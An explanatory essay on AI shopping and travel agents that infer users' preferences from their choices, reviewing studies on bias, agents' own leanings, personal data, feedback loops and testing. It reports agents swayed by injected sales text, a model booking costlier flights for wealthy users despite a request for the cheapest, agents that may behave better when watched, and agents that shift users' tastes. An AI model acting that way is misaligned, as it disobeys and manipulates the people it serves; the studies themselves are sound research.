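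A partial correction can still help. People click on search results near the top even when better ones are further down. Researchers measured this bias by tracking eye movements, and search engines improved their rankings by correcting for it, without a complete theory of what searchers want.

For most other biases, the theory isn't developed enough to use. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues admit that they know of no formal technique that combines psychology and machine learning in the way they propose. Psychologists can usually say in which direction a bias pushes people but not how strongly, which an agent would need to know to decide between one small bag and two.

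### Algorithms trained on rushed choices

If hurried choices reveal less about what people want, an algorithm trained on them should do worse than one trained on careful choices. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity*, using people's tendency to favour others of their own race and gender. Participants chose four films from 42, each recommended by a stranger. The researchers assigned the strangers' names to the films at random, so a preference for names from one's own group couldn't reflect the films' quality.

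The researchers gave half the participants 5 minutes, warned them that this wasn't long, and showed them a clock that counted down in milliseconds. They gave the others 15 minutes and assured them that this was plenty. The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and had both rank films for the same new users.

| Participants | Condition | Extra chance of choosing an own-group film | Algorithm's boost to own-group films |
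|---|---|---|---|
| 981 people | Unrushed | 1.4 points | About 1 place |
| 981 people | Rushed | 3.1 points | 2.7 places |
| 753 white men | Unrushed | 0.8 points | 1.9 places |
| 753 white men | Rushed | 0.5 points | 3.3 places |

The first experiment's results fit the theory but are not conclusive. If its estimates were about as precise as those in the second, chance could explain the difference between 1.4 and 3.1 points. In the second experiment, neither group of men showed a significant bias in their choices, and the rushed men showed slightly less than the others. Yet the algorithm trained on the rushed men's choices was more biased than the one trained on the others' choices. It is hard to explain this by greater bias among people in a hurry.

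The results are more convincing on how algorithms amplify a bias. An algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes much of the noise, and then turns small differences into a ranking. An agent that always picks the most likely option amplifies the bias further. If someone chooses a holiday host of their own race 52% of the time when the homes are otherwise alike, the agent will always choose a host of that race in the same situation.

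Agan and colleagues also examined two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people mostly scroll past without much thought. People You May Know suggests new friends, and users say they consider these more carefully. In video interviews, 662 American users rated how much they wanted to see the posts near the top of their feeds. News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than other posts the user had rated equally. Among 436 of the same users, the researchers found no such bias in the friend suggestions. The results were similar in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims.

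The theory predicts that pattern, but the two algorithms differ in many other ways. The ratings also differed, because participants rated friend suggestions by how familiar each person was, not by how much they wanted to connect.

### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm chose for people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users. The first was the first ten tweets in the user's normal timeline, which Twitter ranked by predicting what the user would reply to, share or linger on. The second was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted more like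 each one.

Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked its political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's selection as a whole was angrier (by 0.47) and more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24). Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. A company that judged the algorithm by engagement would have missed users' dissatisfaction with the political tweets, although engagement reflected their preferences passably for the rest.

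Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each user said they most wanted. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the algorithm's timeline, but mainly because fewer came from the other political side and fewer attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's timeline.

Stated preferences reduced favouritism towards people's own race or religion on Facebook but may have increased it towards their own political side on Twitter. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate. They also had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of them from the engagement algorithm. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from the other side that people would have welcomed.

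Both platforms learn from millions of people, whereas the shopper's agent has one person's record and some knowledge of others. But the shopper's quick reaction and considered answer can also point to different options, and an outsider won't always approve of the considered answer.

### Discarding suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose judging a person's welfare from their choices, without guessing at mental states. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Of the criteria that never overrule a choice, this one ranks the most pairs of options.

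Suppose the shopper, offered a small and a large bag each time, chose the small one on ten Sundays and the large one on ten weekday evenings. Neither bag is better by this criterion, so the agent gets no guidance. Even one slip could have the same effect, because the criterion requires that the person never choose the worse option. An agent could allow a few exceptions, but it would then need an assumption about how often people slip.

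Bernheim and Rangel allow for refinements, mainly discarding choices made under conditions known to be bad. A standard example is an American in London who looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right. We wouldn't infer that the pedestrian wanted to be hit, because they were mistaken about what they were choosing. The bookings on site A could be discarded for the same reason, since the traveller didn't know about the layover.

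The shopper wasn't mistaken about the crisps. The agent will buy the small bag if it discards the evening orders and the large one if it discards the Sunday orders, so whoever decides which conditions are bad also decides what the agent will buy.

In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tedious tasks between two weeks, choosing either two days ahead or just before the work began. Present bias, the extra weight people give to what happens immediately, was far greater when the consequences were certain. This suggests that orders for a snack that will definitely arrive in 20 minutes deserve more suspicion than a weekly shop. But choosing differently in the moment doesn't necessarily mean choosing worse. On Sunday the shopper isn't hungry, and may underestimate how much they will enjoy the crisps.

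The shopper is the obvious person to decide which preference the agent should follow. The company that runs the agent may earn more from large bags, and a psychologist wouldn't know this shopper. But the shopper may answer differently on Sunday and on Thursday night, so the agent could ask at both times. If the shopper says on Thursday night, while ordering, that they'd rather the agent ignored such orders, the two answers agree and nobody else has to choose between them.

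Bernheim and Rangel also disagree with Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues about this problem. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim defends judging welfare by choices because inferring people's underlying objectives can require unverifiable assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about planners and rewards supports him. But discarding choices also requires an assumption, unless the person was plainly mistaken about the options. In the crisps example, both approaches depend on someone's judgement about which self to trust.

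### The case for leaving choices alone

Overriding someone's choices for their own good is paternalistic, and the people doing it are often wrong about what is good. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of its own field, behavioural economics. Employers can raise retirement saving by enrolling workers automatically and letting them opt out. Whether the workers are better off depends on where the money comes from. Some may make up for it by running up credit card debt, and others by visiting their ageing parents less often. More than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 say they wish they had saved more, but wishing requires no sacrifice, so it doesn't reveal what they would have given up at the time.

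Ludwig and colleagues define a person's error as the difference between what they choose and what they would choose after careful thought with all the information available at the time:

$$\varepsilon(X) = D(X) - D^*(X)$$

*X* stands for the person and their circumstances. People who want to leave choices alone assume the error is close to zero. Ordinary recommendation systems rely on the assumption that errors average out to zero among similar people making similar choices. Automatic enrolment is based on the assumption that nearly everyone errs in the same direction. An agent that cut back on everyone's crisps would also rely on that assumption, which would be wrong for a teenage athlete who eats them without regret.

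The considered answer may also be less sincere than it sounds. People know that they are supposed to want vegetables, savings and friends of every background. Agan and colleagues doubt that this explains their Facebook results. Participants didn't know that the study was about race, and none of the 50 whom the researchers asked guessed it. Still, they gave their ratings on a video call with an interviewer, which is hardly the best setting for admitting a bias. The Twitter users filled in an online survey, and many were willing to say that they wanted less from the other political side, so people don't always give the respectable answer. (They may also not have thought it a disreputable one.)

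Stated ideals can also be shallow. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 people's written descriptions of how an AI system should behave. The descriptions averaged 40 words, and the researchers treat them as whatever was at the top of people's minds, probably influenced by what they had recently seen in the media. A shopper who has just read an article about processed food might ban crisps from their basket and miss them a few days later.

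These objections justify leaving people free to buy what they like. They are a weaker defence of an agent that repeats the evening orders by itself, because the shopper who ordered those bags never decided that the agent should keep ordering them.

### What an agent can do about it

The agent can start by giving more weight to deliberate choices. Agan and colleagues suggest using surveys to measure how automatic each kind of behaviour is, then estimating the bias from the differences between behaviours. Suppose the shopper picks the large bag in 60% of one-tap evening orders and 35% of weekly orders. They rate how automatic each kind of order is on a scale from 0 to 1, giving the evening orders 0.8 and the weekly orders 0.3. A straight line through these points implies that they would pick the large bag 20% of the time if they chose with full deliberation. But the bias might stop shrinking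 below 0.3, in which case the answer would be 35%. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues point out that choosing between these shapes requires a psychological model, because there are no data below 0.3.

The agent could also ask the shopper about a small sample of past purchases. If the shopper would happily repeat 18 out of 20 and regrets two late-night snacks, the agent can treat orders like those two with caution and trust the rest of the log. A company might also learn from a survey that 50-year-olds often regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and that student athletes rarely do, and use this as a prior for new customers.

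Asking for confirmation gives the person time to reconsider. The agent could hold a non-urgent evening order until the morning, then ask whether to place it. Ludwig and colleagues suggest testing whether people have thought a decision through by checking if it changes when they receive new information or a different framing. The shopper who still wants the large bag after seeing its price per month probably endorses that choice. The test isn't conclusive, because someone with a firm habit might give the same answer every time and still regret it.

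Frequently asking the user to reflect could also backfire. In *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control* (Dykstra, Exley and colleagues, 2025), people could choose between investments or let somebody else choose. Requiring them to consider the decision made them more willing to hand it over. A shopper who has to reflect on every snack may tell the agent to stop asking and decide for itself. The agent's advice may also affect the user's answer. *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* (Petrova, 2026) reports research in which advice from a computerised agent made future delays feel longer and led people to make more impatient financial decisions.

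Finally, the person can set limits in advance, such as two small bags a week. Ludwig and colleagues point to Save More Tomorrow, a programme that helped people to save without presupposing that everyone should. Workers discussed their finances with an adviser and could commit part of their future pay rises to a pension. Of the 315 employees first offered this advice, 286 wanted it. Among those who met the adviser, 28% raised their contributions immediately, 56% chose to start at their next pay rise and 16% left them unchanged.

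A limit the shopper can lift with one tap on Thursday night won't restrain them much, so lifting it should take effect only after a delay, perhaps of a day. The agent would then sometimes refuse a direct request, which is easier to justify when the shopper asked for the rule. It is uncertain how much such rules help. In a well-known experiment on procrastination, deadlines people set for themselves appeared to improve their work, but *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) failed to reproduce the results.

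When the agent can't tell whether the shopper regrets buying an item, it can leave the item out of automatic orders and let the shopper add it. A shopper who wants the crisps then has to spend a few seconds adding them each time, but one who doesn't want them won't receive a large bag they never asked for.

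## What can go wrong once the agent is acting

So far the traveller and the shopper have made nearly all the choices in their own logs. Once an agent buys for them, its habits affect the purchases, and those purchases may be logged alongside their own. The agent can then choose badly even if it knew their preferences well when it started.

### An agent with leanings of its own

Language models come out of training with leanings, such as a strong pull towards highly rated products. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, treats an agent's choices as a mixture of the person's preferences and the agent's own. The paper calls this the Luce Alignment Model, after Duncan Luce, whose 1959 choice rule is the logit model in a different notation. The probability that the agent picks option *x* from menu *S* is

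$$P_{\text{agent}}(x \mid S) = \alpha\,P_u(x \mid S) + (1-\alpha)\,P_v(x \mid S), \qquad P_w(x \mid S) = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{k \in S} w(k)}$$

The second formula turns any set of weights *w* on the options into choice probabilities. The person's weights are *u*, and the weights the agent would use on its own are *v*. Compliance, *α*, is the share of occasions on which the agent follows the person. Alignment is how closely *v* resembles *u*.

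Perfect compliance and perfect alignment lead to identical bookings, so a traveller can't tell from a flawless record which one is responsible. But if compliance falls from 100% to 90%, an aligned agent books exactly as before, while an agent with the opposite preferences works against the traveller on one trip in ten.

In a laboratory, a tester who can observe both the person's choices and the agent's can tell the two apart by changing the menu of options. Suleymanov gives a numerical example that applies well to choosing flights.

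| Menu | Person picks | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, one-stop and two-stop | 50%, 33%, 17% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Direct and one-stop | 60%, 40% | 47%, 53% |

Under the logit model, removing the two-stop flight can't change the odds between the other two. The person's odds stay at 3 to 2, but the agent's shift from even to 7 to 8. Such a shift means that the agent is following two different sets of preferences. If *A* and *H* are the agent's and the person's probabilities on the full menu, and *A′* and *H′* are those on the shorter one, compliance is

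$$\alpha = \frac{A_x A'_y - A_y A'_x}{A_x H'_y + H_x A'_y - A_y H'_x - H_y A'_x}$$

If *x* is the direct flight and *y* is the one-stop, this gives 1/45 divided by 2/45, or one half. Subtracting the person's half of the mixture leaves the agent's own preferences. On the full menu, the agent would take the direct flight 17% of the time, the one-stop 33% and the two-stop 50%, the reverse of what the person wants.

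However, the shift in the agent's odds is small. It would be twice its standard error only after about 2,700 picks from the full menu and 1,800 from the shorter one. An agent can make that many picks but a traveller can't, so the tester would probably simulate the person, which Suleymanov allows for.

In the field, where only the agent's choices are available, four or more options are almost always enough to recover both the traveller's preferences and the agent's own. But nobody can tell from those choices alone which set is the traveller's. If one set accounts for 75% of the choices and the other for 25%, the agent may be following the traveller 75% of the time or only 25%. A few choices made by the traveller would usually be enough to tell. Suleymanov also suggests comparing compliance in the laboratory and in the field, to catch an agent that behaves better when someone is watching.

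The model assumes that the agent follows one set of preferences or the other on each occasion, but some agents may not work that way. Suppose an agent follows the traveller's preferences on every booking but always adds $15 to the value of a highly rated airline. Its odds never depend on the menu, so the formula would give it a compliance of zero, even though most of its preferences came from the traveller. A faithful agent can also look disobedient from field data alone if the traveller cares about time on work trips and money on holidays, because the traveller's own preferences are already a mixture.

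### What sways a shopping agent

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, measured such leanings with ABXLab, software that rewrites a web page before the agent sees it. They ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. In each trial, an agent had two product pages open in an online shop and had to put the better product in the cart. The products were in the same category, with ratings at most 10 percentage points apart and prices at most 50% apart. In some trials, they added a line of sales text under one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" They also gave 30 people the same product pairs.

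The table shows how many percentage points each advantage added to the chance of choosing a product.

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Sales text | Sales text, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
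| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | Not tested | 9.9 | Not tested |

A higher rating added at least 34 points for 14 of the 17 models. With so few people, the only human figure significantly different from zero was the one for sales text. People's true sensitivity to ratings could therefore be well above 5 points, but it is unlikely to be near 60.

The order of the pages mattered as well. GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always took the product it saw first, whatever the rating or price. When the ratings were equal, most models leaned towards the second one. (Running an agent twice with the order reversed would expose this cheaply.)

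Some of this behavior is reasonable. The agents knew nothing about the user, and it makes sense to go by ratings and price when choosing for a stranger. When two products tie on both, an endorsement is at least some reason to prefer one. The most effective text claimed that Wirecutter, a product-review site, had made the item its top pick. The second most effective was "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which is a real discount.

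The size of the differences hardly mattered, though. A modest advantage in price or rating was enough to change the choice, and a much larger one had little further effect. This is harder to defend, because a traveller who values an hour at $35 would give up an hour to save $100 but not to save $5, and needs an agent that can tell the two apart.

Six of the models also received a one-sentence description of the user. When they were told that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the sales text had almost no effect. When they were told that the user was on a tight budget, they chose almost entirely on price. So a stated preference can override an agent's leanings, but its effect is close to all-or-nothing. An agent that reads "prefers short layovers" might pay almost any price to avoid a long one.

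None of these agents had a record of the user's past purchases, so the experiment measured something close to *v* alone. A record might weaken the agents' leanings, or it might only add another influence on their choices alongside those leanings. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from August 2025, and later models may be harder to sway.

### Menus the agent misreads

An agent can also have the right preferences but apply them to the wrong options. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation. The agent defines economics more broadly than the person does and recommends a paper from the *Annual Review of Political Science*.

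In their model, the agent replaces each menu *S* with its own version, *I*(*S*), and picks the best option from that. The version may leave out things that are on offer and include things that aren't. The only requirement is that enlarging a menu never removes anything from the agent's version of it:

$$S \subseteq T \;\Rightarrow\; I(S) \subseteq I(T)$$

This lets us infer some of the agent's preferences. If it recommends a one-stop flight from a short menu and a direct flight from a longer menu that contains the short one, it must prefer the direct flight, because the one-stop was still in its version of the longer menu. Kops and Tsakas prove that a set of recommendations fits some stable ranking and some misreading of this kind if and only if the preferences inferred this way never form a cycle.

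Passing that test is weak evidence that the agent ranks flights as the traveller does. Suppose the traveller prefers direct flights to one-stop flights and one-stop flights to red-eyes. The agent would rank red-eyes first because they are cheap, but its search tool has a fault and never returns them. Whenever a daytime flight is available, the agent recommends exactly what the traveller wants. It could do so for years, then start booking red-eyes when somebody repairs the search tool.

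The reverse can happen too. Suppose the same traveller's agent shares their ranking exactly, but a badly copied table has moved every label down a row. The agent reads the direct flight as the one-stop, the one-stop as the red-eye and the red-eye as the direct flight. Offered all three, it recommends the direct flight, which is right. Offered only the direct flight and the one-stop, it recommends the one-stop. Offered only the one-stop and the red-eye, it recommends the direct flight, which isn't an option. This example, adapted from one in the paper, shows why retraining the agent on more of the traveller's choices could be the wrong repair.

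Menus with one option help separate errors in how the agent reads options from errors in how it ranks them. If the only flight on offer is a red-eye and the agent recommends a one-stop, its ranking can't be at fault, because there was nothing to rank. Kops and Tsakas show that if the agent misreads options only by swapping their labels, as in the copied table, single-option menus reveal exactly how it reads every option. Its choices from larger menus then reveal its full ranking.

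Kops and Tsakas offer a theory without experiments, and they assume that an agent misreads the same menu the same way every time. But models do sometimes pick items that aren't on the menu. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to recommend items from fixed lists of 200 flights, insurance plans or graduate programmes. In five of the 39 combinations of model and list, all involving Gemini models, fewer than half the trials passed a check that the recommended items were on the list. An agent that buys things should run that check on every purchase, which ordinary software can do.

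### Personal data and a request for the cheapest flight

Priyanshu and colleagues ran that experiment to find out what agents do with a user's personal data. They wrote 32 fictional profiles of a user named Alex, combining good or bad finances with differences in employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. In some conditions the agent could look up the profile, and in others it could read Alex's emails. Alex then asked for something without hinting at wealth, and the agent recommended five items.

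In about 325,000 trials, 8 of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to the wealthier profiles in every area with enough valid trials. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap. When it had access to the full profile, it recommended flights to wealthy users that cost $198 more on average than those it recommended to poor users, and insurance plans that cost $284 a month more. GPT-5.5's gaps were $92 for flights and $122 a month for insurance.

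This could be a guess about what each user is willing to pay. Wealthier people usually pay more to save time, which in the logit model means a smaller weight on price. For this reason, Arcanjo and colleagues included income in the prompt that set their agent's prior. If Alex says only "I have a meeting in Chicago" and the agent has no past bookings, a sensible prior would produce some gap.

Priyanshu and colleagues doubt that the models were simply following preferences, because the effect was larger for wealthy users than for poor ones. Compared with recommendations made without personal data, recommended flights cost $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poor users. For insurance, the differences were $172 more and $14 less. But the relative size of these differences depends on what kind of user the agent assumes when it has no personal data. If it assumes a user of modest means,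 information that the user is rich will change its recommendations more than information that the user is poor.

A request for the cheapest flight is a better test because it leaves little to guess. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, so it disobeyed at least the wealthy users. The exception for the traveller who asked for the cheapest flight from Melbourne doesn't apply here, because it depended on how much that traveller would have hated the layover, and only the users' circumstances differed in this experiment. The models also seldom mentioned that they had weighed anything against price.

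For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap under the same request was only about $20. So the model with the largest overall gap mostly followed explicit instructions, and its behaviour looks more like guessing than disobedience. The headline finding of 8 models out of 13 doesn't distinguish between the two.

A user's wealth can strongly affect what an agent recommends. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) ran 1,200 trials on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, in which a shopping site earned a commission on sponsored products. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 to 80 points.

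The fictional profiles limit what the study can establish. No real person received a flight, so nobody knows whether the wealthy users would have been pleased with theirs. Each profile described someone either rich or poor, which probably gave a clearer signal than most people's data would. The profiles also contained no past flight choices. A real traveller with a large salary and ten cheap bookings would give the agent a reason to discard its guess, but whether it would is an open question.

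Priyanshu and colleagues would object even if the agent guessed correctly. Someone who lets an agent read their email to sort their messages hasn't agreed to let it use a letter about their pension to choose their seat.

Removing data protects the user only if it is the right data. Blocking the financial part of the profile reduced the gap in flight prices to between −$1 and $17, but blocking the employment part raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40%. Limiting how many emails the agent could open widened the gap for some models. Claude Opus 4.8 had a flight gap of $248 after opening two emails, compared with $59 when it could read the whole inbox. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, and when allowed two emails, it nearly always opened the two about money.

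A maximum price in dollars worked much better than the word "cheapest." It brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It would go further to have separate software rank the flights, using a value per hour of the traveller's time estimated from their bookings, because that software would not need to read an inbox.

### How an agent confirms its first guess

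After the traveller's first two bookings, the agent estimated that the traveller valued an hour at about $36, which was just enough to justify paying $70 for a flight that saved 2 hours. Suppose similar flights keep coming up, the agent buys each one, and the airline's order history records each purchase as the traveller's. The agent reads the history, sees someone who always pays $70 to save 2 hours, and updates its estimate by Bayes' rule as usual.

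Another agent saw the same two bookings but started with the prior that favoured low values. Its estimate was about $30, so it declines each of these flights and records each refusal.

| Own decisions in the log | Agent that starts by buying | Agent that starts by declining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $36 | $30 |
| 1 | $43 | $25 |
| 5 | $52 | $18 |
| 10 | $55 | $16 |

The two agents' estimates began $6 apart and end $39 apart, though the traveller has made no new choices. By the fifth flight, the agent that buys would pay $150 to save 3 hours, an offer the traveller had refused. The agent that declines would refuse to pay $80 to save 4 hours, an offer the traveller had accepted. Both agents have also become far more confident, because an agent that always follows its own estimate produces a more consistent log than any human would.

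The mistake is to treat the agent's pick as evidence about the traveller, since the pick depends only on what the agent already believed. If *a* is its pick and *D* the data it used, then

$$p(v \mid D, a) = p(v \mid D)$$

When an agent chooses something on a person's behalf, that choice shouldn't change the agent's estimate of what the person prefers. The log therefore has to mark who made each choice, and the agent has to skip its own when it updates the estimate. An agent that works from a shop's order history can't do this unless the shop records who placed each order or the agent keeps a list of the orders it placed.

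An agent can learn from the traveller's reaction to a purchase, but how much depends on whether they check what was bought. An agent that treats silence as approval is assuming that they do. Suppose the traveller complains about 30% of the faster flights they wouldn't have paid for, and never about the others. After ten flights without a complaint, the odds that they disapprove have fallen to 3% of what they were. If they complain about only 2% of those flights, because they hardly read the confirmations, the odds are still 82% of what they were.

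A basket that the shopper approves before checkout, like the one Olive builds, falls in between. Removing an item is a real choice, but the shopper may leave one in because they want it or because they are in a hurry. An approved item should therefore count for less than one the shopper added themselves.

### Narrower choices

Suppose someone orders Italian food 60% of the time, Thai 30% and Indian 10%. An agent that always orders Italian has a match rate of 60%. An agent that varies its orders in the same proportions as the person matches them only 46% of the time:

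$$0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$$

When a person chooses Italian food more often than any other, an agent scored on how often its orders match the person's choices does best by ordering Italian every night. If the agent also learns from its own orders, it will soon infer that the person only wants Italian.

In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of narrowing in about 110,000 real decisions by 1,000 American Facebook users to follow a page, such as Lady Gaga's or the *New York Times*'s. They repeatedly showed GPT-4o two pages that a user already followed and asked which one the user should follow next. A generic agent was given no information about the user, while a personalised one was given their age and gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. The researchers compared the agents' choices with a random pick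 from each pair, which reflects the spread of the user's actual interests.

Both agents chose more popular pages than the random picks, but the generic agent's shift was over two and a half times as large. The personalised agent narrowed the range of topics by 0.31 standard deviations, and the generic agent narrowed it by 0.21. The personalised agent also narrowed the range of personality types among the pages' followers, by 0.09 standard deviations, while the generic agent widened it. These effects are small, and both agents had little opportunity to choose badly because the user already followed both pages in every pair.

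A second study used a more natural baseline, people's own choices. 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150, and agents running on GPT-5 Mini chose the same number for them. The personalised agent, working from a summary of the person's ChatGPT history, picked less popular items than the person had. Its choices covered about as many categories as the person's but scored somewhat lower on psychological variety (by 0.18 standard deviations). The generic agent's choices were more varied than people's own, but far more popular.

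In the last variation, Matz and colleagues gave the agent the person's actual choices in the same area, such as the films they had picked. Its selections became less varied and more popular than when it had only the general summary. The agent did get better at reflecting differences between people, so those with unusual or wide-ranging tastes tended to receive more unusual or varied selections than others did. But even their selections were less adventurous than those the agent made from the general summary.

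Choosing items one at a time also produced less variety than choosing them together. This is a problem for an agent that books dinner each evening. If it planned a week's dinners at once, it could account for the person's desire for variety. If it books one dinner at a time, it could add an attribute such as the number of days since the last Thai meal, because the plain logit model treats each evening as unrelated to the one before.

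The studies measured only single rounds of choices. They show that an agent can narrow what a person gets, but they didn't test what happens when the agent's picks are added to the record of that person's choices. The flight example suggests that this would make things worse, though that remains an inference.

### When the person's preferences change

Preferences also change without any help from an agent, and a common remedy is to discount old choices. If each booking's weight shrinks by a factor *λ* with every later booking, the agent's belief becomes

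$$p(v \mid D) \propto p(v) \prod_t P(y_t \mid v)^{\lambda^{n-t}}$$

where *n* is the number of the latest booking. For a traveller who flies four times a year, a weight that halves every two years means a *λ* of about 0.92. The whole record then never counts for more than about 12 fresh bookings, however long it grows. Faster discounting would track changes sooner but leave the agent more at the mercy of each slip.

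Changes in a person's preferences are harder to handle when the agent causes them. Suppose it starts buying the traveller a roomier seat for an extra $50. At first the seat is worth only $30 to them, but after four flights they are used to it and it is worth $60. Whether the agent chose well over 20 flights depends on whether we judge by the traveller's original preferences or their new ones.

| Preferences used to judge the upgrades | Gain or loss over 20 flights |
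|---|---|
| Those the traveller started with | −$400 |
| Those they had at the time of each flight | +$80 |
| Those they ended with | +$200 |

An agent that tries to maximise the traveller's satisfaction as it goes along would buy the upgrades, and would succeed partly by changing what satisfies them. Rewarding the agent for satisfaction over a long period, while assuming that preferences stay fixed, produces this behaviour even if nobody designs it.

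*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward an AI system for influencing people in ways they may not want. The paper also compares eight definitions of what it means to serve someone whose preferences change. Each either permits influence that people would object to or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

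A rule that requires approval from both the earlier and the later traveller would prevent the upgrades to a roomier seat, but it would also stop the agent from suggesting a cuisine that the person would come to love. An agent that looks only one flight ahead wouldn't buy the upgrade either, since the first one loses $20. Carroll and colleagues find that such short horizons help only partly. An agent can still change someone's tastes by accident, for instance by booking the roomier seat once because nothing else was left.

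There is little evidence yet on how much shopping agents change what people want. Petrova reports research in which a computerised adviser made people more impatient with money, but it covers only decisions made during the experiment. Matz and colleagues measured what the agents chose and didn't check whether anyone's tastes changed. To detect a lasting change, researchers would have to let agents shop for some people and not for others, then have everyone choose for themselves a few months later.

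### Letting the person choose now and then

Marking the agent's picks in the log keeps the agent from mistaking them for the traveller's choices, but it also leaves the agent with nothing new to learn from. Many recommendation systems deal with this by occasionally showing a random item and seeing whether the user clicks. This doesn't work for an agent that completes the purchase itself. If it declines a $70 flight as an experiment, it doesn't learn whether the traveller would have declined it too. To learn that, it needs the traveller to make the choice, or at least react to it.

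A single choice by the traveller can change the agent's estimate a lot if the agent hasn't counted its own purchases as the traveller's. Suppose the agent that started at $36 an hour has marked its ten purchases as its own and ignored them. It shows the traveller the next offer to save 2 hours for $70, and the traveller refuses. The agent's estimate drops to $28, and it stops buying such flights. If it had counted the ten purchases as the traveller's, the same refusal would only lower its estimate from $55 to $53, and it would take about ten refusals to bring the estimate back to $35.

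An agent needs to take more care when it tries new kinds of option, because a bad surprise leaves the person worse off. Matz and colleagues suggest a control that lets users set how far an agent may stray from their usual choices. A user could allow an unfamiliar restaurant once a fortnight but never an unfamiliar airline for a trip to a wedding, and stated limits such as the peanut allergy would still apply.

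For the traveller's flights, the agent can hand over decisions like the $70 offer, where it is close to indifferent and the traveller loses little except a moment's attention.

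## How to test an agent before delegating to it

Before the traveller lets an agent buy tickets unsupervised, someone should test how often it picks what the traveller would have picked, and how bad its mistakes are. The traveller's own impression isn't enough, since the subjects in Ellis and Huang's study delegated to the more accurate of two agents only slightly more often than chance.

Kim and colleagues finish their study of simulated investors with guidelines for testing systems that learn from choices. Together with precautions from other experiments, the guidelines suggest five steps:

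1. Hold out some choices and score the agent only on those. If it also learns from other customers, hold out whole people. Arcanjo and colleagues set aside 100 people from each dataset and fitted their population model to the rest.
2. Give the same test to two baselines: the agent without any personal data, and a simple choice model fitted to the same record.
3. Measure what the mistakes cost as well as how many there are.
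4. Report the results for different kinds of people, including those the agent serves worst.
5. Reword the prompt, reorder the options and run the test again.

The person also has to make the held-out choices without trying to help the agent. Ellis and Huang didn't tell their subjects that the later choices would measure the agents' accuracy, in case people chose whatever fitted the prompt they had just written.

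Kim and colleagues also recommend inferring the agent's preferences from its recommendations. Suppose the traveller's bookings imply that an hour is worth $35, while the agent's picks imply $60. The agent will overpay for speed, even if most of the test questions were too easy to reveal this.

Testing on simulated customers measures welfare losses exactly and can cover kinds of people that a small sample would miss. Kim and colleagues advise testing a wide range of preferences, because an average can look good while one group does badly. For example, when given long histories, GPT-5 told some disappointment-averse investors to split their money about evenly at a wide range of prices, even though the best split depended on the price.

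Rewording a request tests whether the agent infers the same preferences each time. If it picks one flight for three versions of the request and another flight for the other two, it should ask the traveller or choose a cautious option that respects their stated limits. Five identical answers are only weak evidence that the choice is right, because the agent could repeat the same mistake.

### When a simple model does better

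If the fitted choice model predicts well and the language model doesn't, Kim and colleagues attribute the failure to the language model, as they did when GPT-5 failed to learn disappointment aversion. The operator should then change the language model or let the fitted choice model rank the options.

If both fail, Kim and colleagues suspect that the choices contain too little information to determine the person's preferences. The operator should then ask better questions. But a model can also fail because it is too simple, as an experiment on news comments shows.

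Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, used small language models to predict whether users of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment. The models were given between 3 and 72 of each user's earlier reactions. The larger model, Ministral 3 8B, was correct 54% of the time, while a baseline based only on the share of likes in the user's history was correct 59% of the time. Neither did better than always predicting a like, since 61% of all reactions were likes.

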